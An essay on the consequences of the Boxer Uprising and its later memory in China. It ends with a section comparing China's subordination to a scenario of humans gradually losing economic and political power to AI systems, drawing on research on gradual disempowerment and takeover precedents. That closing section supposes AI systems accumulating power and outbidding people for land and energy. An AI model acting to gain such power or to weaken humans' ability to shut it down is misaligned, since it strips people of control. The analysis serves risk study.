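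China declared itself neutral while Russia and Japan fought on its territory for more than a year. In the peace of September 1905, both agreed to return Manchuria to Chinese administration, except for the leased land at the tip of Liaodong. Japan took over that lease and the southern part of the railway, and China had to consent to the transfer in December. The troops who guarded these possessions later became the Kwantung Army, which conquered Manchuria in 1931.

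Russia and Japan were already rivals in Korea before 1900, so they might have gone to war even without the uprising. But if Russia had kept only railway guards in Manchuria instead of an occupying army, Japan would have been less alarmed and would have had more time to reach a bargain. The war would probably have come later, if it came at all. China recovered the administration of Manchuria because of Japan's victories and American and British pressure for equal trade.

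The critics' case is therefore strong for the decade after 1900, because the debt, the garrisons and the Russian occupation all followed from the events of summer 1900. It is weaker for 1937, because Japan made many decisions of its own between the Protocol and the war.

### The claim that resistance prevented partition

In 1901 *Kaizhi lu*, a small Chinese magazine in Yokohama, took the opposite view, arguing that the Boxers had done China a service by showing the powers that its people would fight. Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Nationalist Party, said in a 1924 lecture that the Boxers' courage had been astonishing. He said that after such a bloody fight, foreigners understood that the Chinese still had national feeling and that nobody could wipe them out.

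This became the standard account in China. In it, the powers meant to cut China up like a watermelon, as they had just done with Africa, and Chinese resistance stopped them. In *Dividing up the [Chinese] Melon, guafen 瓜分*, whose subtitle calls the story a national myth, Wagner traces it to a history that Fan Wenlan published in 1947 and finds it still in schoolbooks, museums and television programmes.

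The uprising's defenders can cite two foreign witnesses who had no sympathy with the siege. The first is Robert Hart, who lived through it. Xinmin Weekly quotes him asking how anyone could exterminate China's 400 million people, and predicting that twenty million or more trained and patriotic Boxers would one day make it impossible for foreigners to live there. In the English text, which The Spectator's *Sir Robert Hart on China* (1900) reprints at length, he added that "the Boxer patriot of the future will possess the best weapons money can buy". He expected this to take fifty years.

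In the same article, Hart wrote that partition might still work if the powers agreed among themselves and did it at once. They would have to stop the arms trade, employ only their own people as soldiers and police, and forbid their new subjects to drill, enlist or carry arms. The Chinese might then stay "in leading-strings" for centuries. The Spectator suspected that this was his real opinion, and that he recommended supporting the dynasty only because it paid him. That is probably unfair to a man who had served the Qing for forty years, but he would hardly have listed the conditions for partition if he thought resistance had already ruled it out.

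Hart's forecast also rested on a mistaken idea of who the Boxers were. In *These from the Land of Sinim*, Hart (1901) described them as an officially encouraged volunteer force. He thought the court had rejected a European-style standing army as wasteful and dangerous, and had taken heart from the Boer farmers who were then holding off the British in the Transvaal. If he was right, the government could raise the same force again whenever it liked, with better rifles. But the Boxer groups in Shandong's villages had grown out of local feuds, and the court spent the spring of 1900 unable to decide whether to suppress them.

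Chinese histories often credit Field Marshal Waldersee with saying that neither the Western countries nor Japan had the brains or the troops to rule a quarter of mankind. The sentence circulates mainly in Chinese, and its German wording is hard to establish. He made a related point in a February 1901 report to Wilhelm II, included in his published papers. He told the emperor not to think of the Chinese as a worn-out people and cited the Boxers as proof that they still had some fighting spirit. But he also wrote that Britain would not want France in Yunnan, Japan would object to Germany in Shandong, and the United States opposed any partition. His report therefore supports both Chinese resistance and foreign rivalry as explanations for why China was not partitioned. Chinese accounts that quote only the remark about ruling a quarter of mankind leave out the rivalry.

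The scramble had slowed before the Boxers reached Beijing, which weakens the patriotic account. In 1898 partition had looked close. Archibald Little, a British merchant in China, warned in *The Partition of China* that the country might be divided, as Poland had been by its neighbours in the eighteenth century, unless Britain took the lead in preventing it. But no power successfully demanded a new lease between the summer of 1898 and the uprising. In April 1899 Britain agreed to stay out of railway business north of the Great Wall, and Russia agreed to stay out of it in the Yangzi valley. In September John Hay asked the powers to keep trade in their spheres open on equal terms. Hart recalled that foreigners had heard partition predicted so often, almost every month, that they had stopped listening.

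Partition was still a danger in May 1900, when the missionary Gilbert Reid wrote in *The Powers and Partition of China* (1900) that China's destiny depended on decisions in foreign capitals. But by then the powers were dividing business rather than territory, and they had good reasons to continue. According to a Western text of the period, reproduced by Pinyin.info, the powers would resist any one of them that tried to absorb China, and they all dreaded governing such a large and stubborn population. The Spectator also thought that governing China would be a burden, and it expected partition to cause endless quarrels and jealousy in Europe.

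The powers also had a financial reason to preserve the Qing state. European investors held more than £50 million of Chinese bonds before the uprising, and if the powers had broken up the state, they would have had to decide who inherited the debt. The indemnity gave their governments a similar interest in the state's survival, so the uprising helped protect China in this respect, though not in the way the Boxers intended.

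Fear of resistance was probably not the main thing holding the powers back. They took nothing in the Yangzi valley and the south, where such fear should have restrained them least because the governors had promised not to fight. In Manchuria, where Russia had no rival on the ground, Chinese irregulars fought the occupation for many months but could not end it. It took the Japanese army to do so. Memories of 1900 did not deter foreign powers at the edges of the empire either. A British expedition fought its way to Lhasa in 1904, and Russia backed Outer Mongolia's break with China after 1911.

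As a defender of the Boxers could argue, the fighting in the north probably taught the powers something about how hard it would be to rule the whole of China. Commanders who had waited three weeks at Tianjin for reinforcements knew that occupying eighteen provinces would take far more men than any of them had. But rivalry among the powers and the loans had already made partition unattractive. Without the uprising, China would probably have remained in one piece, and the powers would have gone on collecting railway and mining rights within their spheres.

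After the uprising, educated Chinese still feared that foreign powers would partition China. In 1910, a "Carved Melon" notice again warned readers of partition, according to *CO129-372* (1910), a Colonial Office file of British official correspondence. One British official thought such statements would be ludicrous if their effect were not so serious. The fear of partition contributed more to the nationalism of the next decade than any belief that the Boxers had won.

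### The New Policies

On 29 January 1901, while still in Xi'an, Cixi issued an edict giving senior officials at home and Chinese ministers abroad two months to propose reforms to government, schools, examinations, the army and finance. Liu Kunyi and Zhang Zhidong, who had refused to fight her war, answered with three joint memorials that became the main plan for reform. The reforms, known as the New Policies, continued until the dynasty fell.

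Much of the court's reform program after the uprising repeated the 1898 edicts that Cixi had cancelled. In August 1901 the court abolished the eight-legged essay, a rigid form of composition that had dominated the examinations for centuries. It ordered the provinces to open modern schools and sent students abroad. It created a ministry of commerce in 1903, appointed the jurists Shen Jiaben and Wu Tingfang to revise the criminal law, and planned a New Army of 36 divisions.

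The greatest change came on 2 September 1905, when the court abolished the civil service examinations. Yuan Shikai, Zhang Zhidong and other governors had argued that families would never pay for modern schools while the examinations still led to office. Japan's victory over Russia that year strengthened their argument, since many Chinese saw it as the victory of a constitutional state over an autocracy. By the official count, modern schools had fewer than 100,000 pupils in 1904 and about 1.6 million in 1909. The number of Chinese students in Japan rose from about 200 in 1899 to perhaps 8,000 in 1905.

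Foreigners who had watched the defeat of 1900 noticed the new army, though Martin, an American missionary and educator who had spent most of his life in China, overestimated it. In *The Awakening of China*, he reported that the government had used its railways to assemble 100,000 trained troops for the autumn manoeuvres, and had ordered eight armoured cruisers and two battleships as the core of a navy. Other accounts put the large manoeuvres of 1905 and 1906 at between 30,000 and 50,000 men, and fewer than half of the 36 planned divisions were ready by 1911.

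The government also regained some decision-making power. In 1905 it paid an American company $6.75 million to cancel its contract for a railway from Hankou to Guangzhou, although it had to borrow from the colonial government of Hong Kong to do so. In 1906 it placed the Maritime Customs under a new Chinese board, which upset Hart. Britain agreed in 1907 to reduce its opium exports from India each year, provided that China also cut its own production. None of these steps affected the tariff, the garrisons or extraterritoriality.

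Changes in who held influence strongly support the view that the defeat made reform possible. Gangyi and Xu Tong were dead, Duan was in exile, and nobody at court could still argue that the old ways would keep foreigners out. The southern governors, whose judgement the war had confirmed, had more influence than before. Cixi also needed to win back foreign governments and her own educated subjects, and reform was a way to appeal to both.

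Yet reform had begun before 1900. Defeat by Japan in 1895 had led to the reform attempt of 1898, and Zhang and Yuan were already training modern soldiers. Without the uprising, governors would probably have continued reforms in their own provinces and had a larger share of their revenue to spend on them. The court would probably have returned to reform after another shock or after Cixi's death in 1908. The defeat of 1900 may have brought national reform forward by several years, but the government then had to build its schools and armies while paying the indemnity.

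### The boycott of 1905 and the revolution of 1911

American law barred Chinese labourers from entering the United States, and immigration officers often treated merchants and students, who had a right to enter, as suspects. The treaty in which China had accepted this exclusion lapsed in December 1904, and the American government wanted a new one. On 10 May 1905 the Chinese chamber of commerce in Shanghai gave the United States two months to change its policy. The policy did not change, and merchants stopped ordering American goods on 20 July.

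The boycott spread to Guangzhou and other ports, and to Chinese communities overseas that had dealt with the immigration officers themselves. Shopkeepers refused American cloth, kerosene and flour, and students held meetings and put up posters. Yuan Shikai suppressed the movement in Tianjin. On 31 August, under American pressure, the court told its officials to restrain the boycotters. The movement then faded in Shanghai, where merchants held unsold American stock, but continued in Guangzhou into 1906.

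President Roosevelt ordered immigration officers to treat Chinese merchants, students and travellers politely, but Congress did not change the exclusion laws. American exports to China had fallen sharply by 1907, but excessive imports of cotton cloth during the Russo-Japanese War, rather than the boycott, caused part of the fall.

Its supporters called this "civilised" resistance and contrasted it with the "barbarous" anti-foreignism of 1900. They told people to leave Americans and their property alone, so that the powers would have no excuse to send troops. The Boxers therefore influenced the boycott largely as an example to avoid. The Boxers were also mostly poor young men from northern villages, while the boycott depended on merchants, students and newspaper readers in the ports, many of them in the south. Since American immigration law caused the quarrel, something like the boycott would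 probably have happened without the uprising, though its organisers might have taken less care to keep it peaceful.

The connection between the events of 1900 and the revolution of 1911 is less direct but easier to trace. Sun Yat-sen, who led failed risings in 1895 and 1900, recalled that people cursed him as a rebel after the first, but that hardly anyone did after the second and many educated people were sorry he had failed. He may overstate the change, since he was writing almost twenty years later and liked to show opinion moving his way. Still, the dynasty was plainly harder to respect after it had fled its capital and accepted the Protocol.

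The New Policies then created the groups that overthrew the dynasty. Students in Japan joined revolutionary societies. The provincial assemblies, which first met in 1909, gave local leaders a place to oppose Beijing. In May 1911 the government took over the main private railway projects and borrowed from British, French, German and American banks to build the lines. Investors in Sichuan rose in protest, and the court moved troops there from Hubei. On 10 October soldiers of Hubei's New Army mutinied at Wuchang, the city where Zhang Zhidong had founded their force. Province after province declared independence, a step the southern governors had not taken in 1900. On 12 February 1912 the Empress Dowager Longyu announced the abdication of the six-year-old emperor, Puyi.

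The revolution did not restore the control China had lost. The new republic accepted the treaties and the debts, and during the fighting the Customs began to hold the money it collected. China regained the right to set its own tariff only at the end of the 1920s. The Qing might have fallen even without the Boxer war, since after 1908 a regent ruled for a small child and hostility to Manchu rule was growing. But the war left the dynasty poorer and more discredited than it would otherwise have been.

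### The village rising and the court's war

Villagers in Shandong and Zhili decided to attack Christians, and the court decided in June 1900 to fight the foreign powers. These decisions had different results, but people who praise or blame "the Boxers" often treat them as one.

The rising alone had killed tens of thousands of people by the end of the summer, nearly all of them Chinese. *Mandarins and Millenarians* calls it primarily an anti-Christian pogrom that sought scapegoats to kill during drought and flood, and compares it with the millenarian movements of late medieval Europe. That description fits the victims better than Hart's picture of patriotic volunteers. But earlier attacks on missions had ended in compensation and punishments rather than occupation. In 1870 a crowd in Tianjin killed about twenty foreigners, including the French consul. China paid roughly half a million taels,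 executed a number of men and sent a mission of apology to France, which was by then at war with Prussia. A far smaller attack could also lead to the loss of territory if a foreign government was looking for a pretext, as when Germany seized Jiaozhou in 1897.

The rising of 1900 was much larger, so the powers would have demanded more than in 1870 even if the court had stayed out. Seymour was marching on Beijing before the court ordered anyone to stop him. Hart believed that Seymour could have arrived on 13 or 14 June if he had left his trains at the broken track and gone across country, and that this would have changed history. If he had reached the legations without a battle, the ministers would probably have asked for stronger guards, the punishment of officials and compensation for burnt missions, which would have been far smaller than the indemnity.

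Most of the lasting damage came from the war between governments. The siege of the legations led to the fortified quarter and the permanent garrisons, and the cost of the foreign armies made up most of the indemnity. Russia could justify occupying Manchuria by citing Qing attacks on its railway and towns. The admirals who seized Dagu share responsibility for widening the war, but the court chose to besiege the legations when it could have protected them or given them a safe route out.

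The supposed benefits also had different causes. Hart and Sun thought the ordinary Boxers had impressed the powers, so any deterrent effect came mostly from the uprising. Reform came more from the court's defeat, which discredited the men who had urged war. The villagers who rose up were not seeking reform, and they had torn up railways and attacked converts whose schools and ideas the reformers often admired.

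### How Chinese judgements changed

Reformers of the time were hostile to the Boxers. In a 1902 essay on the power of fiction, Liang Qichao, still in exile in Japan, blamed popular novels for teaching the Chinese to form sworn brotherhoods like the heroes of legend. He wrote that this had led to the Boxers, who had lost the capital and brought in foreign soldiers. Liang wanted to educate the people into citizens, and he used the Boxers as an example of what happened to a country that failed to do so. As an enemy of Cixi, he also had a political reason to dwell on the disaster she had approved.

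Chen Duxiu at first went further. In a 1918 essay on the arch that China had built for Ketteler, translated in the University of Illinois Library's *Boxer Rebellion*, he described two roads, one leading to republicanism, science and atheism and the other to autocracy, superstition and theism. He told readers that they had to choose the first if they never wanted to see another Boxer rising or another such monument. Chen was then a leader of the New Culture Movement, which blamed China's weakness on the country's own traditions.

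By 1924 Chen had helped to found the Communist Party and had changed his mind about the Boxers. In the party's weekly he now defended them as a legitimate response to foreign aggression. Qu Qiubai, another Communist leader, made a similar argument in September 1925, a few months after police under British command had shot demonstrators in Shanghai. Qu admitted that the Boxers were superstitious but called them a real movement of national liberation. Nobody had found new evidence about Shandong, but Chen and Qu now wanted to lead a mass movement against the same treaties and needed a historical precedent for it.

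After 1949 this became the official view. In 1955 Zhou Enlai, the premier, called the Boxers' struggle one of the foundation stones of the people's victory fifty years later. During the Cultural Revolution official writers praised the Boxers as heroes who had fought foreign and domestic oppressors. In 1967 these writers called the Red Lanterns forerunners of the Red Guards, the young radicals who were then attacking officials and teachers. According to the University of Illinois Library, scholars since the 1980s have paid more attention to village life, local religion and the economy. Chinese historians could also write openly again about the Boxers' superstition and their killing of converts.

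School textbooks changed more slowly, which led to a dispute in 2006. On 11 January *Freezing Point*, a weekly supplement of the *China Youth Daily*, published an article by Yuan Weishi on modernisation and history textbooks. Yuan complained that the books praised the Boxers' resistance but left out their murders and their hatred of everything foreign. He compared this with Japanese textbooks that hid Japan's crimes, and warned that pupils would learn to approve of violence against foreign targets. The authorities closed the supplement on 24 January.

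It returned on 1 March without its editor, Li Datong, or his deputy, Lu Yuegang. The first new issue carried a reply by Zhang Haipeng, a historian at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who argued that foreign aggression had come first and that the Boxers' indiscriminate anti-foreignism was an early, limited form of the Chinese people's struggle against imperialism. Zhang was right that the leases and gunboats came before the uprising, and Yuan gave too little space to what the powers had done in China before 1900. But Yuan was right about the omissions, and the textbooks could have included the murdered converts without contradicting Zhang's argument.

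In 2021, Xinmin Weekly took a position close to Zhang's. It granted that the Boxers had all kinds of faults but held that they expressed the Chinese people's will to resist invasion. It also quoted the Japanese adventurer Miyazaki Tōten, a friend of Sun Yat-sen, who asked his readers whether they would not have joined the Boxers if they had been born in China.

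## What the case can say about resisting AI systems that gain power gradually

By 1900 China relied on institutions that foreigners supervised, and trying to fight foreign power left it with less control for at least a decade. Some researchers expect people to become similarly dependent on artificial intelligence (AI), handing over work and decisions until AI systems hold much of the world's economic and political power. If people then resisted openly, they might regain control or, like the Qing, lose more of it. Writers on AI do not seem to have made this comparison, so it is an inference from the history.

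### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need people to function. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, and states depend on their citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers. The paper suggests that this need for people may be the more important safeguard, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

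AI could remove the safeguard in stages. A company that let AI make its decisions could outcompete rivals that kept humans in charge. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, and businesses would produce less for them. Governments would draw more of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the public. Human soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its people. Revolution has always been the last resort, but a government with good enough AI might detect and stop an uprising before it began.

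Trying to fix one part of this could weaken another. If the state supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, those people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

If AI systems gain power gradually, people might stay rich but decide very little, or AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. The first, milder outcome is closer to China's subordination, in which the government kept its officials and formal sovereignty but could not set its own tariff.

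Kulveit and colleagues still think people can intervene. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems may own. But a country that adopted these limits on its own might fall behind one that did not, so they expect the measures mostly to give people more time.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In his view, these scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political organisation. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks that unless redistribution or other measures soften the losses, AI could produce two hostile blocs, one of people whose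 livelihoods depend on it and one of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier machine-breakers did.

Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist, but a weaker one that they would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Boxer Uprising fits both points, since foreign privilege provoked a revolt that failed to end it.

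His other main point is that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society that people cause because they anticipate very powerful AI, whether or not it arrives. In June 1900, Cixi urged her council to fight because of four demands that the foreign powers very probably never made. People could likewise attack AI systems because of a false report.

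People could also miss a real loss of control because no dramatic event marked it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems and no single defining event. People who lost influence this way might have no obvious target, unlike the Boxers, who could attack a church or a railway.

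Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, used European conquests as evidence about AI. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with tiny forces, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo attributed their victories mainly to better technology and strategy. Critics replied that disease was a major cause of the victories in the Americas, though this does not explain Afonso's success. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. His cases are also about rapid conquest, while China's sixty years under the treaties are closer to the gradual scenario because the powers left the Chinese government in place and worked through it.

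Kulveit and colleagues use colonial history more briefly, pointing to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and a wider audience but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. The example vividly illustrates how relative disempowerment might feel, but it is poor evidence of how it might come about, because those peoples lost their land through conquest and settlement.

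### What could carry over from China

The Qing resisted late. By 1899 foreign loans already took up about two-thirds of the customs revenue, and the powers could land troops faster than China could kill them. People who waited until AI systems ran the banks and the police would have a similar problem. In the 1850s Qing officials could probably have ended foreign control of the Shanghai customs without much difficulty, but they kept it because it worked. People might wait for a similar reason, since each transfer of work to AI in the gradual scenario also brings an immediate benefit.

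Divisions among decision-makers made the delay worse. The court's ministers still disagreed about the war after it had begun, and nobody could give orders to all the Boxers. Disputes over AI would divide countries and companies as well as governments. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely. Some places might then keep humans in charge. But if the most automated economies also became the strongest, the others would find it hard to restrain them.

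The southern governors made a separate agreement with the foreign powers, partly to protect their trade. Companies and regions that depended on AI for income would have the same motive to stay out of a fight against it. The governors could bargain because they controlled their own troops and tax revenue. Workers whom AI had replaced would have much less to offer, so any separate agreement would probably favour owners and officials whose cooperation still mattered.

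The closest parallel is revenue. China's customs duties passed through a service that foreign creditors trusted, and in 1911 even the revolutionaries mostly didn't interfere with them. A government that drew most of its taxes from a few AI companies would also hesitate to damage them. AI could create this dependence by doing its work well, without deceiving anyone.

### Where the comparison breaks down

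Rivalry among the powers helped to save China from partition. Rival companies and governments also build AI, and people could try to play them off against one another. But Kulveit and colleagues see competition as the main reason companies and states would hand over decisions to AI. Rivalry could therefore speed up the loss of human control, which makes the AI case look worse than China's.

The powers also needed Chinese taxpayers to pay the indemnity, so they had a reason to keep the Chinese state working. AI systems would lack this reason for restraint in an economy that needed no human labour. If AI replaces most human work, this is the most important difference between the two cases, and it too suggests a worse outcome than China's.

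Until then, workers can still refuse to cooperate. Jedlička mentions strikes in the creative industries, including the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, in which unions demanded rules on the use of AI. Such strikes resemble the Chinese boycott of 1905 more than the Boxer Uprising, because they put pressure on the other side without giving it a reason to use force.

Several of the powers answered to voters at home. Public criticism did little to stop the looting of Beijing, but the Chinese minister in Washington later persuaded the US government to return part of its share of the indemnity. Chinese villagers had no vote in London or Washington, whereas many of the people affected by AI today can vote for the lawmakers whose laws AI companies must obey. This difference favours human control for as long as elected governments can enforce their decisions.

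People can also still switch AI systems off, whereas no Chinese official could recall a foreign fleet. A developer that found a model unsafe could stop training it or withdraw it from use.

One company's decision to stop its AI systems would not bind its rivals, and stopping the systems would be much harder once hospitals and tax offices depended on them. People's ability to stop AI systems therefore helps them keep control now, and is a reason to set limits before dependence grows.

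### Ethiopia, India and the record of unequal wars

Open resistance to foreign power sometimes succeeded elsewhere. In 1896 Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army at Adwa, and Italy recognised his country's independence. Most of Ethiopia's regional rulers had brought their troops to fight for him, while China's best-armed governors kept theirs out of the war. Menelik also had to fight only one foreign power, and Italy was one of the weaker ones.

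In India in 1857, soldiers of the East India Company's Bengal army rebelled and took Delhi, but many princes and most of the Company's other regiments stayed loyal to Britain. After crushing the rebellion, Britain replaced the Company's rule with direct rule by the Crown and raised the proportion of British soldiers in the army. It also promised not to take the princes' territory.

A single case cannot supply a base rate, which is the share of successes among all comparable cases. Someone who knew only about Ethiopia would expect open resistance to succeed, while someone who knew only about India would expect it to fail. China in 1900 is also famous because it was so violent, and quieter refusals leave less of a record. It is unclear whether to count the uprising as a success, since some writers think it deepened subordination and others credit it with preventing partition or forcing reform.

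In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) looked for general patterns in wars between unequal sides. He took most of his cases from the Correlates of War, a standard academic list, and used wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments, and kept a war only if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. This left 197 wars between 1800 and 1998. The stronger side failed to win nearly 30 per cent of them, though this includes stalemates and unfinished wars.

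The result depended heavily on how the two sides fought. When both used the same approach, for example when one regular army attacked another, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the time. When the approaches differed, usually because the weaker side avoided open battle and fought as guerrillas, the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time, though that figure comes from only 22 wars. The battle for Beijing fits the first pattern, since the Qing defended forts and city walls against a direct attack.

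His 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers about 200 wars and shows that the stronger side's advantage shrank over time:

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2 |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5 |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1 |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8 |

These figures do not apply directly to AI. The threshold of 1,000 deaths excludes strikes, boycotts and most riots, which are the most likely forms of early resistance. The 2001 list also has no entry for the Indian rebellion or the march on Beijing, though it includes a "Russo-Manchurian" war of 1900. *How the Strong Lose Wars* is a later study that uses a newer list of wars, but it defines an unequal war in much the same way and so has similar limits.

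The measure of strength is a bigger problem because it leaves out technology. Arreguín-Toft counts the Second Opium War and China's 1894–95 war with Japan as failures for the stronger side. China lost both, so its huge population must have made it the stronger side in his figures. By the same measure, humanity would be far stronger than any group of AI systems, which have no population.

His explanation for why weaker sides sometimes win is more useful than his percentages. He argues that a strong country expects a quick victory, and when the war drags on, its public or its elite loses patience and forces it to withdraw. If AI systems ran an army with few human soldiers, fewer people on its side would die in a long war, and its owners would feel less pressure to stop. Guerrillas would then lose much of the advantage they gained in those wars by prolonging them.
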